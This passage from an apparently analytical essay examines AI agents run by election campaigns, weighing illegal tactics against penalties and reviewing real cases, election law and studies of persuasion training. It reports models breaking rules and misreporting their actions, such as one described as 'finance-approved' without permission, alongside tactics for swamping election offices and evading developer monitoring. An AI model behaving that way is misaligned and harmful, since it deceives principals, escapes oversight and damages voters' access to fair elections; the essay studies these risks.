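Only exposure before the election would stop the agent. Even if it were certain to pay a fine in September, it would lose 500 votes because of the fine and gain 1,500 from the tactic.

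By this calculation, the agent uses the tactic if the chance of early exposure is below 25%. An agent that maximises the chance of winning takes more risks when its candidate is behind, so it would accept a chance of up to about 28%. If the candidate were still 2 points behind in the final week, it would accept up to 66%.

Losing the seat is the only later penalty such an agent would care about. The tactic in the example raises the chance of winning from 31% to 35%, so it is worth using unless the chance of forfeiting a victory because of it exceeds 13%. The real chance is usually much lower. The best-known modern exception is the 2018 race in North Carolina's ninth congressional district, where the Republican Mark Harris led by 905 votes. The state elections board ordered a new election after finding that an operative working for his campaign had run an illegal absentee-ballot scheme. Harris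 didn't stand in the new election, but he won a seat in a neighbouring district in 2024.

Human consultants weigh these tactics differently because they risk going to prison and losing future clients. An AI agent faces neither risk. Its candidate can go to prison, but on the goal-maximising reading this matters only if it happens soon enough to prevent the victory.

### An agent that treats the law as a limit

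An agent could instead rule out every illegal plan before comparing the rest, so halving the fine or the chance of detection would not change what it did. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers build AI agents this way, partly to prevent "AI henchmen", their term for agents that, like the goal-maximising campaign agent, are loyal to their principals and willing to break the law for them.

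Such an agent still needs a policy for disputed cases. A sensible one would be to avoid whatever a court would probably find illegal and take close questions to the campaign's lawyer. Avoiding everything that a court might conceivably condemn would mean giving up a good deal of ordinary campaigning, and an agent that did everything no court had yet condemned would behave much like the henchman whenever the law was new. Obeying the law still leaves lawful but unfair tactics available, and an agent that has given up the illegal ones has more reason to use them.

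### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The message told them to "save your vote" for November, implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

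The calls broke several rules. Federal law forbids faking caller ID to defraud or cause harm, and these calls appeared to come from a prominent local Democrat. Federal law also forbids most calls in an artificial voice to people who haven't agreed to receive them. New Hampshire law forbids voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

| Proceeding | Months after the primary | Result |
|---|---|---|
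| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 8 | $6 million fine |
| State criminal trial | 17 | Not guilty on all 22 counts |
| Civil suit by three voters and the League of Women Voters | 21 | Magistrate judge recommends $7,500 for each voter and an injunction |

The fine in the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) came to more than $600 for each of the nearly 10,000 calls. The company that carried the calls agreed to pay another $1 million. At the criminal trial, the defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't sanctioned it. The civil case required less proof, and because Kramer didn't appear to contest it, the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

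The fine is larger than the budget in the invented race, and it might well deter a consultant who expected to pay it. Kramer said after the verdict that he would not pay. The fine would not deter an agent that only needed to get past polling day. It is not known whether the calls kept anyone at home. The three voters who sued all realised the voice was fake, and all voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025).

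### The Florida sham candidate

In 2020, the Democratic state senator José Javier Rodríguez was defending his seat in Miami-Dade County. Alex Rodriguez, a machine parts salesman who lived outside the district, entered the race as an independent. Frank Artiles, a former Republican state senator, had offered him $50,000 to run.

Florida law allows people to put up such a candidate but not to pay for one, according to CBS News. The state limited contributions to $1,000, and reports of what Artiles paid range from $44,000 to $50,000. The sham candidate received 6,382 votes, according to the Brennan Center, and the Republican, Ileana García, won by 32. Without the sham candidate on the ballot, the incumbent would have needed a net gain of 33 votes, about 0.5% of that candidate's total, to keep the seat.

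Four years later, a jury found Artiles guilty of making excessive contributions, conspiring to make them and procuring a false candidate's oath, but acquitted him of a fourth charge about a voter registration form (Local 10's *Former Sen. Frank Artiles gets jail, probation after guilty verdict* (2024)). He received 60 days in jail and five years' probation. According to WSVN, the judge said, "While the overall scheme was mostly legal, Mr. Artiles did break the law." The judge withheld a formal conviction, so Artiles didn't become a convicted felon, and suspended the sentence while he appealed (NBC Miami). Alex Rodriguez, who testified against him, had already served six months of house arrest, according to Floodlight's *‘They stole an election’; Former Florida senator convicted in ‘ghost candidates’ scandal*.

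Some Democrats called on García to resign, but she stayed in office and won re-election in 2022, before the trial. A goal-maximising agent would count the affair as a success. In the invented race, a vote that moves from the rival to a sham candidate shifts the margin by one vote, as does a rival supporter who stays at home. The agent would need 6,001 such votes, and it might get them lawfully by praising a genuine minor candidate, as the StarkFreedom super PAC openly set out to do in 2026.

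### Mass challenges to voter registrations

Georgia lets any voter challenge another voter's registration in the same county. Before the January 2021 runoffs that decided control of the US Senate, a Texas group called True the Vote announced challenges to 364,000 Georgians. It had found them largely by matching the voter file with change-of-address records. Such a match is weak evidence that a voter has moved away, since students and soldiers often forward their mail without giving up their home. Most counties took no action, and a federal judge stopped two counties from removing about 4,000 voters.

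Fair Fight, a voting-rights group, sued True the Vote under the part of the Voting Rights Act that bans intimidating voters. In January 2024, a federal judge ruled that True the Vote's challenges hadn't amounted to intimidation, although its list "utterly lacked reliability". The New Hampshire court noted that judges disagree on whether private citizens can enforce this part of the Act. If they can't, enforcement depends on the US attorney general, whom the president appoints.

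In 2021, Georgia's legislature confirmed that one person may challenge the eligibility of any number of voters. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, counted nearly 100,000 challenges over the next two years and traced about 89,000 of them to six people. As a result, counties removed at least 2,350 voters from the rolls and marked at least 8,700 more as challenged, which can mean they have to prove they are eligible.

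If the agent in the invented race challenged 20,000 of the rival's likely supporters and succeeded at the same rate, about 470 would be removed from the roll. Many of those people would really have moved away and wouldn't have voted in the district anyway. The tactic would therefore take few votes from the rival directly, and news of it might anger more of the rival's supporters into voting.

### Public messages to super PACs

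A candidate may not privately ask a super PAC for a particular advertisement, but the FEC's coordination rules don't cover a request addressed to the general public. So candidates post their requests on their campaign websites, stating what voters in certain places "need to know" and summarizing the rival's faults. Super PACs read the page and make the advertisement. Critics call the practice redboxing because the text often sits in a red box.

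Gabriel Foy-Sutherland and Saurav Ghosh found that more than 200 candidates for Congress did this in 2022. Complaints to the FEC have led to no publicly known penalty, although Philadelphia has restricted the practice in its own city elections. The pages are therefore lawful in federal races, but they defeat much of the purpose of the rule against private requests.

AI could make super PACs more useful to candidates. People at a super PAC may take days to notice a candidate's new web page and turn it into an advertisement. If both sides used agents, the super PAC's agent could draft the advertisement in minutes, and the candidate's agent could revise the page each night as new polling came in. Neither would need private information from the other. Super PACs would then give candidates nearly everything that open coordination does.

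### Searching the law for loopholes

People found all the openings described so far, but the security researcher Bruce Schneier expects AI to find many more. His argument, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (May 2026), starts from the recent success of AI models at finding flaws in software. Mozilla, for instance, had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Schneier argued that a model that can do this should also be able to find loopholes in a tax code, since a tax code, like software, is a set of rules that turns inputs into outputs. He extended the argument to any complex set of rules that powerful people want to evade.

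The flaws in Firefox have been found, but Schneier was only predicting that AI would find legal loopholes. He was confident that investment banks were already secretly using AI to look for them, but gave no example of one it had found. He also expected many of the results to be useless until lawyers and accountants had checked them.

Election law looks like a good place for an agent to search for an advantage. A House campaign must follow federal statutes, FEC regulations, decades of the commission's opinions, state law and the practices of several county offices. Few campaigns can pay a lawyer to read all of it for that purpose. An agent could read it in an afternoon and compare it with the law in the other 49 states to find restrictions that the campaign's state has not adopted.

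Legal tactics are harder to test than attacks on software, which can be tried immediately, because a legal argument remains uncertain until a court rules. That uncertainty matters less to a campaign than to a bank, which has to pay the tax if its tax scheme fails. If a court rejects a campaign's argument a year after the election, the campaign has already received the votes. The agent therefore needs only an argument good enough to avoid an injunction before polling day.

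Closing loopholes is also slow. Schneier points out that software companies can fix a flaw in days, while countries generally take years to amend their tax codes, and lobbyists try to stop them. In election law, the legislators who would have to close a loophole may owe their seats to it. They could use AI to check a bill for loopholes before passing it, at very little cost, if they wanted to find them.

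### Filing more than an office can process

People have already overwhelmed election offices without much help from AI. In August 2022, activists sent Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, about 37,000 challenges to voter registrations. In the same weeks, supporters of Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election sent near-identical requests for voting records to offices across the country. Staff had to handle the challenges and requests while preparing for the midterms.

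When volunteers all send an election office the same letter, the office can prepare one answer. An agent could write each filing separately, with its own facts and legal grounds, so somebody would have to read every one. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 challenges would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The agent could also file a complaint about every small error in the rival's financial reports and tell reporters that the rival was facing dozens of complaints.

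Nobody has documented a campaign agent doing this, so it remains a forecast. There are also ways to resist it. Federal law forbids systematic removals from the rolls in the last 90 days before a federal election. States can require challengers to have personal knowledge of each voter they challenge, and election offices can use AI to sort filings. But making it harder to file would also obstruct citizens with good reasons to ask for records.

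A goal-maximising agent gains from the delay its challenges cause even if it loses every case, because an election office that spends October on them has less time to answer voters' questions or staff polling places. This helps the agent only if it hurts the rival more, so the agent would concentrate on offices that serve mostly the rival's supporters.

### The state of federal enforcement

The FEC could not punish anyone throughout the 2026 general election campaign. The six-seat commission needs four members to open an investigation or impose a penalty, but had only two, according to Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and Trump fired a Democrat. Over the next 19 months, it accumulated more than 300 unresolved enforcement matters. About a third were nearing the five-year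 limit for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood (2026), *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*.

The commission kept publishing financial reports and asking about errors in them. However, it couldn't issue advisory opinions, so a campaign unsure whether a plan was legal had no official way to find out. CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* reports that in July two members of the House, one from each party, asked the commission for help with AI chatbots.

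The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission on 7 December 2026, after a committee had advanced them on a party-line vote (Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Confirming both would give the commission two Republicans and two Democrats. A penalty takes four votes, so any one of the four members could block it. The agency has also lost many experienced staff, so it would probably take a long time to clear its backlog.

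The FCC's rules on voice calls are stricter. Shortly after the New Hampshire robocall, the agency ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers may still use such voices with the recipient's prior consent, and the law has some exemptions, although Wisconsin Public Radio describes the ruling as making AI-generated voice calls illegal. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, trial judges no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the law.

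People who receive an illegal call can claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. If the agent called 200,000 voters without consent, its campaign could owe $100 million, 25 times its budget. That risk would deter a business that planned to keep operating, but a campaign committee may have spent all its money by the time the first voter sues.

### State laws on deceptive AI content

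By September 2025, 28 states had laws on political deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Some ban deceptive content and others require a label. The laws typically apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election (WashU Law's *Political Media*). Several have had setbacks in federal court.

| State law | What it does | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Bans knowingly distributing deceptive AI election content | Struck down in August 2025 |
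| California, AB 2655 | Makes large platforms block deceptive content about candidates | Struck down in August 2025; the state appealed |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Bans deceptive content without a disclaimer | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Montana, SB 25 | Regulates deepfakes of candidates | Blocked in September 2026, for the plaintiffs only |
| Minnesota, 2023 law | Bans deepfakes meant to influence elections | Still in force while lawsuits continue |

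The judge rejected AB 2655 because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains. The other losses were on free speech grounds. A law that restricts speech because of its content has to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. In *Kohls v Bonta*, the court accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes but found that AB 2839 went further than necessary.

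The Montana judge reasoned the same way. A political committee had altered photographs of candidates in its flyers to add pride flags and pronouns, and three of the candidates complained to the state. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* notes that the order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so the law still binds every other campaign in Montana. Minnesota's ban survived its first test because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction. An appeals court thought that was too long for an emergency, a reason unrelated to free speech (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).

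### The free-speech objection and a reply

Critics of these laws argue that they catch satire and ordinary political insult along with fraud. The plaintiffs in the Hawaii case were the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post an AI image of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". A disclaimer would have made the image legal, but Act 191 required its letters to be at least as large as any others in the picture. On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout. O'Brien said she would rather post nothing, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Speakers who misjudged whether a reasonable viewer would be fooled risked prosecution.

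According to State and Federal Communications' (2026) summary of the ruling, the judge thought the state could protect elections in milder ways, such as teaching voters to recognise deception and relying on existing defamation law.

The Campaign Legal Center (2025), which supports campaign regulation, replies in a brief defending AB 2839 that voters have an interest in free speech too, because they need accurate information to decide how to vote. The Supreme Court has long accepted this interest as a reason to make campaigns disclose their donors. The Center argues that the same interest justifies labels on AI content and a ban on fraudulent AI advertisements.

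The argument is stronger for labels than for bans, since a label adds information and leaves the speech in place. A law with a short, modest label and a clear exception for satire would avoid much of what O'Brien objected to. But the milder remedies that the Hawaii judge preferred are seriously weak against an agent that cares only about winning, because a candidate who sues for defamation has to prove that the campaign knew its claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and will wait months or years for a verdict. Only an order issued before the vote would change the agent's calculation, and a judge would have to decide within days whether a political message was deceptive. Those who fear censorship have good reason to worry about giving judges that power.

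## How AI models behave when they are set to win votes

An agent that will do anything to win is a thought experiment, so a campaign would have to use a real model. It could train the model to win, by rewarding whatever gains support until the model does it by habit, or instruct a finished model to win. An instruction gives the model a goal for one job but leaves in place the habits its developer trained into it, such as refusing some requests. Training can unintentionally erode those habits because the reward measures only support.

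In experiments, small models trained only to persuade have usually become less truthful. Models merely given an instruction mostly follow their rules, but break them more often when no permitted method will complete the task.

### Training on simulated voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to win simulated elections. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so both are tiny compared with leading models. The title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

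Each model read the biography of a real candidate for Congress and wrote two one-paragraph speeches for that person. El and Zou told it to make each speech as compelling as it could while staying faithful to the biography. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 voters, who each read both speeches, wrote down their thoughts and chose a speech.

El and Zou tried two ways of training the model on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the speech that most voters preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each voter had thought. They used 1,024 biographies for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the tests, the trained model's speeches competed against the untrained model's. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the speeches for disinformation and populist language.

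| Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Speeches with disinformation | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% |

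The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. The share of Qwen's speeches containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.0%, so the 22.3% is a relative increase.

These rises are small enough to be due to chance. Training increased the number of speeches with disinformation by between 13 and 16 in every 1,024, which is less than one and a half standard errors. The margins of error that El and Zou report show only how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied when it read the same speeches three times.

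"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked for numbers or statistics that weren't in the prompt, so it would count a true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere but miss an invented scandal without figures. The populism check covered phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which human speechwriters often use. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained models said the same candidate opposed the "radical progressive left's assault" on it.

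The voters were also unusual, because their personalities came from a collection of character sketches that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models won by slightly more than before, and populist language rose by an average of 19%, but disinformation in the election speeches didn't rise on average. The increase in populism therefore looks fairly robust, while the increase in election disinformation depends on who the voters are.

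El and Zou tested only their sales task on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly what the simulated customers had predicted. This suggests that training on simulated people can produce text that real people like better. It doesn't show that real voters would reward an invented statistic. El and Zou point out that people can use outside knowledge to penalise one.

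### A test with a fixed list of facts

A year later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers used records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented facts much more reliably than in a political speech.

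The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for how far it moved the juror. With a stubborn juror, who initially put the chance of conviction at 10%, the smaller of their two main models raised that to 59% before training and 96% afterwards. Its invented claims also increased from about one per trial to more than six. In an 1804 case about a man killed during a ghost scare, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The prosecutors also became pushier, urging the juror to update its belief.

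The habit carried over to situations outside the training. The same models invented more facts when they played an estate agent trying to get a buyer to view a house, or a nutritionist advising a patient.

The experiment did not involve an election, and the juror could not look anything up. The larger Qwen model was both the juror and the auditor that counted the inventions. Still, an increase from one invention to six is hard to dismiss as noise. The training was also more intensive than El and Zou's, with the model improving over 100 steps instead of learning once from a fixed set of choices.

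Other training has been less harmful. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that training models to favour a company didn't significantly increase how often they deceived its customers. Training on examples graded for deception made the models' lies more successful but not clearly more frequent. The study covered only a few open models, but it suggests that the harm depends a good deal on what the training rewards.

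Wei and colleagues also looked for remedies. Describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. The models sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their written reasoning just before using them. Penalising each forbidden tactic worked better. After 200 training steps, the number of forbidden tactics per trial had fallen by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness had improved by only about a quarter. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini improved both results, though false or distorted claims were harder to eliminate than bullying.

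A campaign could therefore train a fairly honest persuader if it accepted some loss of persuasive power.

### How falsehoods spread without a liar

Some of the false claims in these results were mistakes that the models couldn't detect, rather than lies. Wei and colleagues showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether each was true, and the models often answered yes. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same inventions, and they did worse in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly.

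Even after the researchers trained the models to spot made-up claims almost perfectly, the models used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Training still rewarded whatever swayed the juror.

Selection can spread a falsehood even if neither the model nor the campaign knows it is false. Suppose that 5% of a model's drafts contain an invented figure, and that such a draft beats one without an invented figure 60% of the time. If *p* is the share of drafts with an invented figure, their share among the winners of random pairings is

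*p*² + 2 × 0.6 × *p*(1 − *p*).

If the model learns to write exactly like the winners, one round of selection raises the share from 5% to 6%, five rounds raise it to 12%, and ten rounds raise it to 25%. El and Zou trained on a single round of choices and found a rise of about one percentage point. A campaign agent that learned from voters' replies every night for ten months would go through about 300 rounds.

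Models can become less accurate even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. In their study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers verified a sample of its ratings. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

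| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply that a second model rated most persuasive | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information instead of facts | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

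In the last row, researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and false claims had no additional effect. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence made it produce over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most likely explanation is that a model pressed for more facts soon runs out of the ones it knows well.

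A model's knowledge also varies by subject. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on real candidates, models made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates in all three countries, despite instructions to rely on facts (Nature Asia). Vargiu and Nai suspect that gaps in the models' knowledge are the cause. If they are right, models would also make more inaccurate claims for a little-known House candidate of any party, because their training data contains very little about such a person.

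In the best case for texting in the invented race, 20,000 voters reply. Under the average conditions in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a model made 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16% of them were inaccurate. Under the most persuasive conditions, it made 22.1 claims, and 29.7% were inaccurate. At those rates, the campaign would send about 18,000 inaccurate claims under average conditions or about 131,000 under the most persuasive ones, and any recipient could take a screenshot. Even a goal-maximising agent might restrict its chatbots to a checked list of facts if it thought reporters would collect the errors.

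Checking facts wouldn't make the conversations fair. David Rand warned that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). An agent could accurately describe the rival's three worst votes in Congress and leave out the other 900.

### Models that only receive an instruction

An instruction can have similar effects if the model gets repeated feedback on its work. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, describes an experiment in which GPT-4, with no further training, rewrote a tweet about a news story 11 times to make it more engaging. The tweets became more engaging, according to another model, and more toxic. A sober report of a deadly crowd crush in Seoul turned into a warning that the reader's city could be next. Asking for tweets that weren't toxic reduced the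 effect but didn't remove it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a campaign agent that rewrites its messages after seeing how many clicks they get would be in the same position.

The dissertation also covers the Machiavelli benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. AI agents played text adventure games in which the researchers had labelled more than half a million scenes for deception, harm and the pursuit of power. Agents trained to maximise their score behaved less ethically than agents that chose at random. Simple measures helped, and in one game a language model told to behave ethically passed up an achievement that required killing a character. The benchmark was an early sign that reward training and instructions can conflict, but behaviour in fictional games that reward murder is a poor guide to how agents would behave in office work.

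Later tests are closer to what a campaign would ask for. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), models ran competing businesses in a simulation and emailed each other. The researchers didn't encourage dishonesty, yet a classifier labeled 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned. Most of these made false factual claims that the sender could have checked. A business was more likely to send a misaligned email when it was low on stock or had just received one. More capable models were no more honest. The simulation had no human customers, and only one person checked the classifier's labels.

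*Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, has the most careful measurement of rule-breaking. They gave ten models seven kinds of routine computer work, such as keeping a cloud budget from running out. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. The researchers ran each model 168 times under varied conditions. They counted a violation only if the state of the computer showed that the model had taken the shortcut, regardless of what the model said it had done.

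| Model | Runs in which it took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% |
| Six other models | 6.5% or less each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. In some of those runs the rules allowed it or were vague, so the rate of plain disobedience was lower. A model with no violations in 168 runs could still have a true rate of almost 2%.

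Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical made little difference. In the budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and stopped. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash made a similar transfer without permission and called it "finance-approved". A campaign agent that made a false report like this would not be faithful on any reading, because the candidate would be basing decisions on it.

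An agent working for a trailing campaign may well run out of permitted ways to carry out an order to win. This would happen if it had done everything lawful by the last week of October and still forecast a deficit of 2,000 votes. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a reminder of the rules, or an official way to report being stuck, cut violations from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. A candidate could try the same thing by telling the agent that an honest forecast of defeat is an acceptable result, since an order to win implies that it isn't.

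The benchmark's tasks were short and had no lasting consequences. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign that the models were planning against their users, and the models seldom mentioned that they might be in a test. In a campaign, the agent would face many more such choices, and a person would review few of them.

### What developers allow

Developers limit political use both through rules for customers and by training their models to refuse some requests. Their rules differ considerably.

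OpenAI is the strictest on campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids using its products for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or discouraging people from voting. It defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI can restrict the accounts of customers who break the rule. Some campaign-related work is still allowed, so a press secretary can probably ask ChatGPT to proofread a statement, but an agent that texts 200,000 voters on a candidate's behalf would clearly break the rule. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* repeats the ban and adds that OpenAI doesn't carry political advertisements.

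Anthropic used to have a similar ban. Its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* ruled out campaigning and lobbying, including candidates' use of chatbots that pose as them. A September 2025 revision narrowed the ban to voter targeting and uses that deceive people or disrupt democratic processes. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* now lists creating campaign content among legitimate requests. Claude could therefore write the candidate's speeches, but using it to choose a message for each person in the voter file would probably break the rules.

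Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, bans impersonating people to deceive and making misleading claims about democratic processes, but it doesn't ban campaigning itself. Much of what the agent would do is therefore allowed with Gemini, so long as it's honest.

OpenAI's 2025 guidelines for its models allow persuasive political writing for a broad audience but not writing that exploits the traits of a person or group to manipulate them. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk to test for before release and said it would rely on these guidelines and its ban on campaigning instead. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for.

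Rules against helping people seize power would rarely stop an agent from working on a campaign. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, the model should refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately. But the document lists winning an election among the fair ways to gain power, and a House seat carries little power. The rule would apply if the agent turned to fraud, voter suppression or large-scale disinformation. OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used to erode participation in civic processes, which would cover an agent that tried to keep the rival's supporters from voting.

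### Whether the models comply

Anthropic tests Claude with 600 requests about elections, half harmful and half legitimate. In Anthropic's 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). AI Productivity reports lower scores, 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet, in longer conversations designed to draw the model into an influence operation step by step. Anthropic also said that its newer models, with their safeguards on, refused nearly every task in a test of whether they would run influence operations on their own.

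These results come from a developer's tests of its own products. The difference between 100% and 94% matters because people can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the company might notice the attempts and suspend the account.

The tests also concentrate on requests that are harmful in themselves. A text message praising a candidate's record on rents is harmless, and a model that writes it has no information about whether ten people or 200,000 will receive it. OpenAI therefore has to enforce much of its ban by monitoring customers. One of its automatic checks flagged and refused El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on their election task through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's system accepted the sales and social media versions.

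In January 2024, OpenAI banned the start-up Delphi over Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Delphi had built it for a super PAC that supported Phillips. The super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

### Using an open-weight model instead

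Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer can't see what a campaign asks it to do and has no account to suspend. Some developers set licence conditions, such as Meta's ban on using Llama for disinformation, but they have little chance of finding out who breaks them.

Open-weight models don't necessarily behave badly as supplied. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' benchmark tested ten models, four of them open-weight. None of those four took the shortcut more than 6.5% of the time, far less often than the two Gemini models. The greater risk is that a campaign can then train an open model on any goal it likes.

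That training is cheap. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. If the campaign rented one for $5 an hour, it could train a speechwriting model on simulated voters for $10, plus the cost of the simulation. Small models can also become very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the best of at least 12 replies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at each turn. This raised Llama's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models can match "massive, proprietary AI systems" in this way.

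Findings differ somewhat on which training works. Hackenburg and colleagues gained almost nothing from training models to imitate successful conversations. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments helped by 0.3 standard deviations, while a further stage based on preferences added nothing. The studies used different material, which may explain the difference.

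Getting good data is harder for a campaign. The second model in Hackenburg and colleagues' study learned from 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions before and after. At the reply rate in Wisconsin, the invented campaign would hold 2,000 conversations over the whole race, and most of those voters would never say whether they had changed their minds. The campaign could train a model on simulated voters instead, but El and Zou's results with two simulated audiences suggest that a model may learn different habits from different simulations. A consulting firm that works for 100 campaigns could collect enough real conversations to train a model and sell it to all of them.

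Running its own model would also make the campaign responsible for more of the safeguards. If the model invented a criminal record for the rival, no developer's filter would catch it, and the campaign would have to answer for the claim. If the campaign used Qwen, the rival could mention in an advertisement that it relied on a Chinese company's model. An agent free to choose might therefore use a well-behaved commercial model for speeches and accounts, where mistakes are embarrassing and the rules allow the work. It might use an open model for the mass texting that OpenAI forbids.

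## Two rival campaign agents, and what the winner keeps

If the rival campaign in the invented race also buys an agent, the two agents' effects may cancel out. If each agent converts 1,000 of the other side's voters, the candidate is still 6,000 votes behind, and AI becomes one more expense that both campaigns have to pay. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will decide many elections, but it assumes that the two agents are equally capable and equally scrupulous, and it ignores how they affect everyone else.

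### The Tullock contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for contests in which both sides spend money on winning a prize and neither gets its money back. The first example in a survey of such models, Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, is two parties advertising for office. If one side spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first side's

chance of winning = *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ).

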